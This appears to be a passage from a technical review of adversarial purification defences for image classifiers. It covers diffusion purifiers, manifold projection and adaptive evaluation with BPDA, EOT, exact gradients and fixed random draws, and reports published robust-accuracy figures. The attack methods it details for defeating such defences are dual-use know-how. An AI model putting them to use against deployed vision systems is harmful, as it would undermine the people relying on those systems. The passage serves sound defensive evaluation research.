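FID doesn't depend on which purified image came from which original. If a purifier replaced each attacked image with a clean test image other than its original, using each clean image once, the purified and clean sets would be identical. The FID would be zero, although no image had returned to its original. With ten equally common classes and random assignment, only about 10% of the labels would be right. Liu and Wei found that purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, but they found no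 consistent relation between FID and robustness across purifiers and settings.

Paired measures compare each purified image with its own original. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares features from a trained network, and lower values mean more similar images. In *MANI-Pure* (2025), DiffPure raised the SSIM of attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0.818 to 0.834 and lowered their LPIPS from 0.391 to 0.211. The paper's own purifier, which adjusts the noise it adds, reached an SSIM of 0.927 and an LPIPS of 0.114. These results suggest that purification makes attacked images look more like the originals.

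Liu and Wei found the opposite in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where SSIM fell from 0.965 for attacked images to 0.796 after a standard diffusion purifier. The purified images were about as similar to their originals as those in *MANI-Pure*, which had an SSIM of 0.834. Most of the disagreement comes from the attacked images, which were much less similar to the originals in *MANI-Pure*, possibly because of a stronger attack or different image processing. Whether purification appears to improve similarity therefore depends heavily on how much the attack reduced it, so a paper claiming an improvement should report similarity both before and after purification.

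### Calibrating the measurement

The experimenter should apply a manifold test to clean images, attacked images, and clean images with random noise of the same length as δ before applying it to purified images. If the test can't separate the clean images from the noisy ones, it is too coarse for perturbations of this size, and a purified image that scores like a clean one may still be off the manifold. If attacked and noisy images score alike, the test responds to any disturbance, so a better score after purification shows only that the purifier removed something noise-like.

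The noise has to match the attack in length (L2 norm) as well as in the maximum change per colour value. Song and colleagues compared their attacks with random whole-number changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. This noise is about 61% as long as an attack that changes every value by the full 8. It harmed accuracy far less than the attacks did, but that may be partly because it was shorter.

A clean image shifted by one pixel is a useful fourth control, because it should score like a clean image despite its large ℓ2 distance from the original. The experimenter can express each purified image's score as a percentile of the clean test images' scores. A score at the 50th percentile is typical of a clean image. If most purified images have distance scores below the 1st percentile, the purifier has probably made them unnaturally smooth.

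### The argument for projection

PixelDefend gives a reason why moving an attacked image back towards natural data should restore its label. The classifier had few training examples in regions of low density, so its answers there are unreliable, and a small move towards higher density shouldn't change what the picture shows. Yoon and colleagues make a similar argument for moving along the score. On CIFAR-10, one version of their method raised accuracy from 0% to 85.5% against attacks computed without the purifier, while clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.1%.

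In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used data with a known manifold to test whether projecting an attacked image onto the manifold returns the original. The images in their dataset, FONTS, are made by a program that shifts, scales, shears and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For each attacked image, they searched for the program settings that produced the image closest to it. The result was almost always the original test image.

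This is the most direct evidence that projection can undo an ordinary attack. However, the search fixed the letter and typeface at their true values, information a real purifier doesn't have, so it couldn't have returned the wrong letter. The program also has only six adjustable transformation settings, while the images have 784 pixels, so random noise would have had over 99% of its squared length in normal directions. Projection would have removed nearly all of that noise too.

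Stutz and colleagues got a similar result on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They approximated the manifold around each image by the flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from an attacked image to this surface was about equal to the length of the perturbation. But a random vector would also keep about 97% of its length after losing 50 of its 784 dimensions.

### The dimpled manifold account

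Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold account to explain why a short step off the manifold changes the label. Natural images can be pictured as a flat sheet in a room, with pandas and gibbons scattered across it. In this account, the decision boundary lies almost along the sheet, dipping slightly below the pandas and rising slightly above the gibbons, whereas it is commonly imagined as a wall cutting through the sheet between the two kinds. A tiny vertical step therefore crosses the boundary, and because the step doesn't lead towards real gibbons, it looks like noise.

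They trained small networks on two- and three-dimensional data and saw the boundary first move close to the data and then develop shallow dimples, as the account predicts. For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. It fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which the account also predicts.

For real images, they used the autoencoder's tangent directions. The next table compares their ℓ2 attacks with what random directions would give. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The percentages are approximate because they come from average length ratios.

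| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attack's squared length along the manifold | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Expected share for a random vector | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Share of the attack's effect on the scores due to its tangent part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an attack restricted to tangent directions, relative to a free attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Expected relative length for a random set of as many directions | 7 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |

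The attacks were mostly off-manifold, but so is random noise. Their tangent part was smaller than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST it was considerably larger than chance would predict, perhaps, as Shamir and colleagues suggest, because even a linear classifier can recognise the digits well. The last row uses the formula that Fawzi and colleagues derived for nearly flat boundaries and supports the same conclusion. The small effect of the tangent part is also unsurprising, because an ℓ2 attack follows the gradient. If the classifier is nearly linear over such a short distance, each part contributes to the effect in proportion to its squared length.

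These measurements therefore don't show that training makes the classifier especially sensitive in normal directions, which is one of the account's two main claims. They do support projection as a remedy for ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, removing the normal part of a perturbation would leave about 18% of its length and 4% of its effect. That would usually restore the label if the purifier had the right tangent directions and the attacker hadn't planned for the projection.

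### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attacker can also search only among points on the manifold, and projection leaves those points unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. The spheres are the data manifold by definition, so the test doesn't need a stand-in for it.

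"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, using 50 million training points, and observed no errors on 20 million test points. It then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, rescaling the point to length 1 after every step to keep it on the sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

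Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away such errors can be. For a model with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23.

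The theorem applies to any model that makes errors, but it doesn't imply that a model must make them. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, suited to the problem, on unlimited data, and it learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest amount of data is enough for a near-perfect classifier if it uses distances between points. Random pairs are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one. Linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. The on-manifold errors come from how standard networks learn this task, so the natural remedy is a better classifier rather than a better projection.

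Real images give similar results, although their manifold can only be approximated. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class and altered its latent code until the classifier made a mistake. By their definition, the result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the most probable true label is still the original one. The changes made visual sense, for example removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. As they increased the amount of training data, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, while that of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for.

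*Distance Learner* (2022), which trains a network to predict a point's distance from each class's manifold, also reports adversarial examples on concentric spheres. The network accurately predicted small distances from the manifold on synthetic data, including in 500 dimensions. This doesn't establish that it can measure distances for photographs, because its training depends on manifolds that the experimenter can sample freely.

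### Perturbations that carry predictive features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that people ignore but that help to predict the class. This would explain the result of their experiment, which Shamir and colleagues describe in a two-class version. A first network learns to tell cats from guacamole. An attacker then alters every cat image until this network labels it guacamole, and every guacamole image until the network labels it a cat. A second network trains only on the altered images, with the labels the attacker produced. It never sees a normal-looking cat labelled as a cat, yet it classifies a significant fraction of ordinary test images correctly.

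Shamir and colleagues reply that the dimpled boundary can explain the result without such features. The attack shifts the cats slightly down and the guacamoles slightly up. When the second network trains on the shifted images with their new labels, it learns almost the same boundary as the first. They consider the two accounts compatible and loosely identify non-robust features with the off-manifold directions.

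If a pattern helps to predict the class in natural images, those images must vary along it at least slightly, so its direction isn't strictly normal to the manifold. By the denoising formula above, the best denoiser removes 80% of any displacement along a direction in which the data's standard deviation is half that of the noise. It would do this to clean images too, weakening a useful signal along with the attack. This could explain part of the loss in clean accuracy that purifiers cause.

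An experimenter could test this by repeating the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with purified attacked images. If the second network still classified ordinary test images well, the purifier must have left the predictive part of the perturbation in place. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the purifier might have damaged the images in other ways. Training another network on purified clean images with their correct labels would show how much damage the purifier does.

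### Why projection guarantees neither the original nor its label

Projection leaves the tangent part of the perturbation in place. Liu and Wei give a formula for this when the data are Gaussian and the purifier moves along the score. A step of size h multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/v in a direction where the data have variance v. If v is 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it, a step of 0.005 halves a perturbation normal to the manifold but leaves 99.5% of a tangent one. After ten steps, 0.1% of the normal part and 95% of the tangent part remain. The same steps move a clean image 5% of the way towards the mean along the manifold.

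The nearest point on the manifold may also belong to another class. In the two-sphere data, suppose an attack pushes a point from radius 1 straight outwards to 1.16. The inner sphere is then 0.16 away and the outer one 0.14, so projection moves the point to the outer sphere, at radius 1.3. The corrected point lies on the manifold, but it is 0.30 from the original, and even a perfect classifier would assign it to the outer sphere.

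Restricting the purifier to a small region around the attacked image reduces the risk of changing what the image shows, but may also preserve the attack. *NADD* reports that keeping the purified image too close to the attacked one can reconstruct the perturbation, so it requires a minimum distance as well as a maximum. A learned model may also shift the image further. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that diffusion models push unfamiliar images towards the closest points in their training distribution. Classifiers often train on rotated or recoloured images, which are avoided when training diffusion models. A purified image may therefore fit the purifier's training distribution closely without matching the original or being easier for the classifier.

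### Right label, off the manifold

An off-manifold output may have the right label but lose it after a tiny further change. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the off-manifold point was 0.024 from the boundary, compared with 0.24 for the clean input.

Distance from the manifold doesn't determine how fragile the label is, though. In the dimpled account, a panda image becomes easier to attack if it moves off the manifold towards the decision boundary, and harder to attack if it moves the other way. To find out which has happened, the experimenter can search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label, starting from each corrected image and from its clean original, and compare the lengths of the two changes. If the change from the corrected image is typically a tenth as long, the defence has restored the label but very little of the original's robustness.

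## Repeating the test against an attacker who knows the defence

The cosine, the random controls and the manifold tests measure how a defence handles the attacks in the test set. If those attacks were aimed at the classifier alone, even a near-perfect reversal shows only that the defence removes perturbations of that kind. An attacker who knows the defence can choose a kind it does not remove.

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the clean input is (1, 0, 0) and the margin is u + 4v. A defence that projects every input onto the first axis removes 94% of the original attack, (−0.1, −0.4, 0). An informed attacker would instead put the whole perturbation along that axis, for example (−1.1, 0, 0), so a would be 0 and the label would stay wrong. The defence still helps, because it raises the length of the shortest successful perturbation from 0.24 to 1. The 94% figure doesn't measure this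 fourfold gain, which only an attack on the defended system reveals.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works, and targets the purifier and classifier together. The recovery rate is unsuitable here because it counts only images that fool the undefended classifier, and an adaptive perturbation may fool the classifier only after the purifier has altered it. The experimenter should therefore report robust accuracy over all images, then measure a, the cosine and the distance to the anchor point again on the new attacks.

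### Obfuscated gradients

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image. If g is the purifier, the chain rule gives this gradient as

∇L = Jᵀv,

where v is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image g(x'), and J is the matrix of slopes that describes how each value of the purified image responds to each value of the input. If J is missing, wrong or very noisy, PGD moves in poor directions and the defence looks robust even though successful perturbations exist.

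Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They describe three forms of it: shattered gradients, which don't exist or point the wrong way; stochastic gradients, which change with the defence's random draws; and gradients that vanish or explode, which can happen when a defence runs a network many times in a row. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, most of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

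### Treating the purifier as nearly the identity

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, and the slope is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real purifier to obtain g(x'), but replaces J with the slopes of a smoother function when calculating the gradient. The simplest choice is the identity matrix, which makes the gradient equal to v. This is justified because a purifier should return almost the same image, so g(x) ≈ x. Individual steps are slightly wrong, but many of them together can still produce a successful attack. The real purifier has to stay in the forward calculation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward calculations didn't work at all against PixelDefend.

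BPDA can overstate robust accuracy because the function it substitutes for the defence can have similar values but very different slopes. A perfect projection onto the manifold barely moves a natural image, but it removes any change normal to the manifold. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues found that about 3.2% of the squared length of their attacks lay along the manifold. If v, the gradient BPDA uses, were split the same way, its cosine with the true gradient would be √0.032, or 0.18. A BPDA step would then raise the loss only 18% as much as the best step of the same length.

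Lee and Kim (2023) give an extreme example in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. DISCO, a purifier that predicts the clean colour of each pixel, had 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA but 0% under an attack that used DISCO's actual gradients. High accuracy under BPDA may therefore mean only that the approximation was poor, though low accuracy is still conclusive evidence that a defence fails. In their comparison of attacks, Wang and colleagues describe BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

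### Averaging over random draws

When a purifier uses random numbers, a gradient from one run applies only to that run's draws. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, aims instead at the average loss over all the draws r that the defence might make:

maximise E[ L(f(g_r(x')), y) ].

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker computes K gradients with different draws and follows their mean.

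Too few draws make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose each gradient consists of a part common to all draws and a random part five times as long, with the random parts perpendicular to the common part and to each other. The cosine between the mean gradient and the common part is 1/√(1 + 25/K) for K draws, which gives 0.20 for one draw, 0.53 for ten, 0.67 for twenty and 0.89 for a hundred. The first few extra draws help most, but the error is still large at twenty.

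Averaging can also hide a successful direction. If a change raises the loss for half of the draws and lowers it equally for the other half, the mean gradient along it is zero and the attack stalls. Following the gradient for either half could still fool the system about half of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, call this a gradient dilemma and propose attacking selected draws instead of averaging over all of them.

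### The early purifiers

The next table shows how these techniques affected four defences from the 2018 study. The perturbation limits differ, so the rows aren't comparable with each other. The first accuracy in each row comes from the defenders' own tests.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
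| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% | BPDA |

The inventors of random resizing had tried an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns, but the attack overfitted to those patterns. They called an attack on the full range "computationally impossible". EOT succeeded against the full range, even when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong in all ten runs. PixelDefend's inventors had also argued that an attack through their purifier was impractical, because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. An adversarially trained classifier was no more robust with PixelDefend than without it.

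Defense-GAN is the most informative case for the manifold argument. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner searched among the images its generator can produce and found adversarial examples every time, with perturbations on average only 1.46 times as long as those needed against the unprotected classifier. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged and let the attack through. Defense-GAN withstood this attack because its search for the nearest generated image is inaccurate and moves the input to a different one. Some of its robustness therefore came from this inaccuracy, and a more accurate projection could have weakened the defence.

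Including an adaptive attack in a paper became normal after 2018, but the attacks were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although each defence's paper had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. BPDA and EOT may not suit a particular defence, so surviving them doesn't show that it would survive an attack designed for it.

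### Re-evaluating diffusion purifiers

DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. Nie and colleagues took adaptive attacks seriously, but DiffPure runs its network about a hundred times, and differentiating directly through all those steps takes a lot of memory. They therefore used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient instead of storing every step. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. They then used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

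Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in twenty steps and is small enough to differentiate directly. They calculated the attack on the surrogate but tested it on the full purifier. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole process by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The first four rows of the next table are Lee and Kim's results for DiffPure, and the last three are Liu and colleagues'.

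| Attack on DiffPure, limit 8/255 | Attack steps | Draws averaged per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 100 | 20 | 81.45% |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 200 | 20 | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with surrogate gradients | 100 | 20 | 63.60% |
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 20 | 1 | 69.04% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 20 | 10 | 55.96% |
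| PGD with exact gradients | 200 | 20 | 48.93% |

The purifier is nearly the same in every row, so most of the 35-point range comes from the attacks. The two strongest attacks gave results within about two points of each other, although the teams used different gradients and samples of 512 and 1,024 images. This makes it more likely that the lower figures are close to what PGD can achieve.

To isolate the error from the adjoint method, Lee and Kim tested a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten denoising steps, which was small enough for them to compute exact gradients. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients. A surrogate with too few steps can also overstate robustness. For ordinary DiffPure, measured accuracy rose to 50.12% when the surrogate was shortened from twenty steps to ten, and to 62.93% when it was shortened to four.

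Part of AutoAttack's weakness was a programming error. Liu and colleagues found that its version for random defences accepted an attacked image as soon as the system misclassified it once. An image that the system misclassifies in one run out of ten could therefore end the search, then get the right label in the final test. They changed the program to run each candidate image twenty times and keep the one on which the system had the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to their result for PGD with ten draws.

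BPDA also hid differences between purifiers. GDMP, a diffusion purifier, can steer its output towards the input image to preserve what the picture shows. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with steering based on each of two similarity measures.

| Steering | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| By squared pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
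| By SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions look alike under BPDA, and steering appears to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness. The stronger attack shows that steering reduces robustness substantially, probably because an output closer to the attacked input keeps more of the perturbation. The size of the reduction is uncertain, however, because Liu and colleagues measured 40.82%, 40.97% and 38.18% for the same three versions, using only twenty steps and ten draws.

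Attacking the classifier without the purifier is also useful, because a purifier can make a robust classifier less robust. One adversarially trained classifier in Lee and Kim's tests had 69.03% robust accuracy by itself. With a diffusion purifier in front, robust accuracy fell to 58.24%, and doubling the number of noising steps reduced it to 52.97%. The DiffPure paper had reported that the combination helped, but its attack used adjoint gradients.

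### When the attacker knows the random draws

In a fixed-randomness evaluation, the attacker and the defence use the same random draws, so the attack can't fail because the draws changed. The experimenter fixes the seed, computes the attack with the resulting draws, and reuses them when running the defence on the attacked image. Liu and colleagues call this the deterministic white-box setting. It measures how well the purifier resists an attacker who can predict exactly what the purifier will do.

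The usual account of diffusion purification is that the added noise washes out the perturbation. With fixed draws, subtraction shows the limits of this account. The clean and attacked images receive the same noise n, so it cancels when one noisy image is subtracted from the other:

[√α(t*) · x' + √(1 − α(t*)) · n] − [√α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · n] = √α(t*) · δ.

At DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting, α(t*) is about 0.9, so about 95% of the perturbation's length reaches the denoiser. The added noise n makes the perturbation hard to distinguish for anyone who doesn't know n, but doesn't subtract the perturbation. Any further removal has to happen during denoising.

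Liu and colleagues tested this with two purifiers built on DiffPure's design. One has a smaller network than DiffPure and uses DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every denoising step. The other uses DDIM, whose denoising steps are deterministic. The table gives the DDPM purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
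| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of them | 16.80% |

Giving the attacker only the starting noise reduced accuracy by less than two points, while giving it all the random draws removed 64% of the robust accuracy. The DDIM purifier, whose only randomness is the starting noise, lost almost all of its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. If the starting noise removed the perturbation, this knowledge should have mattered little for either purifier. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and that their ability to remove perturbations can be weak.

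The DDPM purifier still provides some protection. The classifier alone had 0% robust accuracy under the PGD attack, compared with 16.80% with the purifier under the known-draws attack. A known-draws attack is tailored to a single set of draws, so its result doesn't estimate the accuracy of a deployed system that makes new ones. The gap between 47.27% and 16.80% is the useful quantity because it shows how much the measured robustness depends on the attacker's uncertainty.

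Plots of the loss suggest why. The loss rises steeply along the direction found with known draws and more gently along the direction found by EOT. Adversarial training makes the loss flatter in all directions. As Liu and colleagues averaged more draws, the EOT direction came closer to the known-draws direction and accuracy fell, but each additional draw had less effect.

### Training the purifier on adversarial perturbations

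Liu and colleagues propose to improve the purifier by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise. The procedure alternates between two steps. It first adjusts a perturbation to raise a fixed classifier's loss on the denoised image, then trains the diffusion model to reconstruct the clean image from an input that contains both noise and the perturbation.

The diffusion model was trained on Gaussian noise, so the procedure first converts the perturbation to a Gaussian distribution. It draws one Gaussian value for each value in the perturbation and arranges them in the same order by size, so that the largest Gaussian value replaces the largest perturbation value, and so on. This keeps part of the adversarial pattern. Without the conversion, the quality of the generated images fell much further, with an FID of 13.6 compared with 5.2.

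Under PGD with twenty steps and ten draws, the training raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% and the DDPM purifier's from 47.27% to 51.46%. Further training on clean images left the DDPM purifier at 47.27%, and training on perturbations chosen by pixel error instead of the classifier's loss gave 46.97%. The gain therefore came from using perturbations aimed at the classifier, rather than from extra training alone. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the draws, which is better evidence that the purifier removes more of the perturbation.

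The improvement is modest in other tests. Under the repaired AutoAttack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 56.25% to 58.20%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, accuracy rose from 46.92% to 48.02%.

Liu and colleagues made DiffPure more random by adding a noisy correction to each denoising step, without adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. Robust accuracy can rise because of better removal of the perturbation or more randomness, and the known-draws test helps distinguish the two.

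### Attacks that steer what the purifier generates

A diffusion purifier is a generative model, and an attack through it can influence what it generates. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that this undermines the idea that purification projects attacked images onto the natural data manifold. According to their theoretical analysis, a gradient attack on the whole system mainly targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so the purifier's outputs follow an adversarial distribution instead of the natural one.

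Measurements on attacks computed through the purifier could show whether this holds for a particular system. If the attack steers the generation, the purified attacked image should be far from the anchor point, even with the same draws. It may still look natural and so pass a manifold test. If the purified image is close to the anchor point but has the wrong label, the more likely cause is the classifier's sensitivity to a small remaining difference.

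*DiffBreak* attributes diffusion purifiers' apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once. *TARO* (2026), a paper on a newer diffusion purifier, repeated *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes and limits them by perceptual similarity. Under this attack, a version of DiffPure built on a more recent diffusion model had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack doesn't follow the usual 8/255 limit, so this result isn't a further fall from 46.84%, but it shows that robustness under one definition of a small change may not carry over to another. *TARO* reports that its own purifier was substantially more robust.

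### How much credit randomness deserves

A deployed defence can make new random draws for every input and keep them secret, which the usual full-knowledge threat model allows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave their attacker the classifier, the defence and the distribution of the draws, but not the draws themselves. If no perturbation within the limit works for most draws, this secrecy protects the system even against an attacker who knows everything else.

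Liu and colleagues found some support for this. They restricted the DDPM purifier to 128 known sets of draws and computed one perturbation from the average gradient over all of them. This perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single set. They argue that this challenges the idea of one direction that works for every draw. But they used only one gradient step, and more steps might have produced a better perturbation.

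The protection also weakens if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an attacked image gets a wrong label in 20% of runs, the chance of at least one error in ten independent submissions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* both criticise evaluations that ignore this risk. Clean images need the same test. If the purifier causes a clean image to get a wrong label in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one error in ten submissions is 40% even without an attack.

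Robustness that depends on secret random draws isn't evidence of repair. For example, a defence might choose between two purifiers by tossing a coin. Each purifier fails completely against its own type of perturbation, and no single perturbation within the limit defeats both. An attacker who can't see the result of the toss succeeds half of the time, so robust accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can see it always succeeds. The toss prevents half of the errors, but neither purifier removes the perturbation that defeats it. A paper could reasonably recommend such a defence, as long as it doesn't claim that the 50% comes from purification.

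### The order of checks

The following order starts with the cheapest checks. Each result affects how to read the next one.

| Check | What it measures | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack the classifier alone, then apply the defence | Removal of perturbations made without the defence in mind | Low accuracy settles the matter, while high accuracy says little |
| 2. Attack the whole system with exact gradients, or with a surrogate if memory is short | Resistance to an informed attacker | An upper bound on robustness |
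| 3. Add attack steps and averaged draws | Whether the attack in check 2 was strong enough | If accuracy is still falling, the earlier figure was too high |
| 4. Fix the random draws | Robustness that doesn't depend on chance | A large drop means that randomness did much of the work |
| 5. Attack the classifier with no purifier in front | What the purifier adds | If accuracy is as high without it, the purifier adds no robustness |
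| 6. Measure a, the cosine, the random controls and the distance to the anchor point on the strongest attacks | Whether the defence still reverses the perturbation | A fall from the values in check 1 means that the reversal was specific to the old attacks |

When a test includes several attacks, the experimenter should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on entirely different images, only 20% of images survive both. For a random defence, the experimenter should choose the attack that makes the model fail most often on each image over many runs, then measure accuracy with new random draws.

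Check 3 can take a long time. Lee and Kim estimate that a single experiment with thirty network evaluations per purification would take almost ten days on one high-end graphics processor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner nevertheless reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten times as long to break isn't more robust.

### Signs of a failed attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest the attack has failed rather than that the defence has worked:

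- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps.
- An attack that can't use the defence's gradients beats one that can. A defence called thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its inventors' gradient attack, but only 67% under attacks copied from another model.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image altogether. Defense-GAN's inventors had used an unlimited attack, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.
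- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

The absence of these signs of masked gradients is weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case. Nie and colleagues relied on the absence of one sign when they tested DiffPure with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack succeeded less often than AutoAttack, and they took this as direct evidence that masked gradients didn't explain their results. Later attacks with better gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy by more than twenty points.

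Lee and Kim's own purifier is an example of this. Its robust accuracy was 89.38% under Square Attack and 88.40% under BPDA. BPDA uses gradients and lowered accuracy slightly more, as expected, so comparing the two attacks does not reveal a problem. But PGD with surrogate gradients reduced robust accuracy to 55.82%.

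## Testing defences that attack the input a second time

A defence that attacks the input a second time uses gradient steps much like those of PGD, but choosing their direction is hard. The attacker knows the correct label and moves the input away from it, while the defender has neither the correct label nor the clean image and doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the input.

### Directions that need no correct label

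The most direct rule lowers the score of the class the classifier currently predicts. If an attack has succeeded, that class is wrong, and lowering its score may restore the correct one. If the image is clean, the predicted class is usually right, so the same step is an adversarial attack.

Wu and colleagues measured both effects on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which labelled 8,492 of the 10,000 test images correctly. PGD fooled it on 2,908 of these and failed on the other 5,584. They then attacked the predicted class of all 8,492 images. Of the 2,908 fooled images, 2,889 changed label and 1,928 (66%) returned to the correct class. But the classifier now mislabelled 2,551 of the images that had withstood PGD. Using this second attack as a defence would have cut the number of correct answers from 5,584 to 4,961.

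A defender therefore needs either a way to detect attacked images or a different direction for the second attack. Hedge Defense raises the loss for all classes together. The anti-adversary method raises the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, whereas the direct rule lowers it. Other defences, such as ZeroPur, work on the features rather than the classes. The "reverse attack" of Mao and colleagues (2021) changes the image until the features of several randomly altered copies resemble each other more than they resemble those of other images.

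### Attacking until the label changes

Morimoto and colleagues use the direct rule and rely on a detector to separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. Their method treats every input it receives as adversarial, so it can keep attacking the input until the label changes.

One argument for attacking the input a second time assumes that the first attack found the smallest perturbation δ that causes a misclassification. The attacked image then lies just past the decision boundary, and moving it back by a tiny fraction of δ restores the correct label. If only the wrong class and the correct class matter, and the classifier is nearly linear over this distance, the gradient that lowers the wrong class's score points along −δ. The defender can compute this gradient without the clean image. The direction doesn't have to match −δ exactly, as long as it leads into the correct class.

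They tried the second attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool. FGSM computes the gradient once and then tries longer and longer steps along its signs. BIM resembles PGD without the random start.

The original attacks were these three, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA, LocalSearch and HopSkipJump. JSMA uses gradients to pick a few influential pixels. LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time and uses only the class scores, while HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label. For each attack on each of three datasets, Morimoto and colleagues collected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Their success rate is therefore a recovery rate in the sense used here. The ranges below cover the three versions of the second attack.

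| Original attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.3–99.9% | 99.1–99.2% | 91.9–92.6% |
| BIM | 99.8–99.9% | 99.7–100% | 99.1–99.9% |
| DeepFool | 94.4–97.8% | 99.9–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 99.8–100% | 99.2–99.4% |
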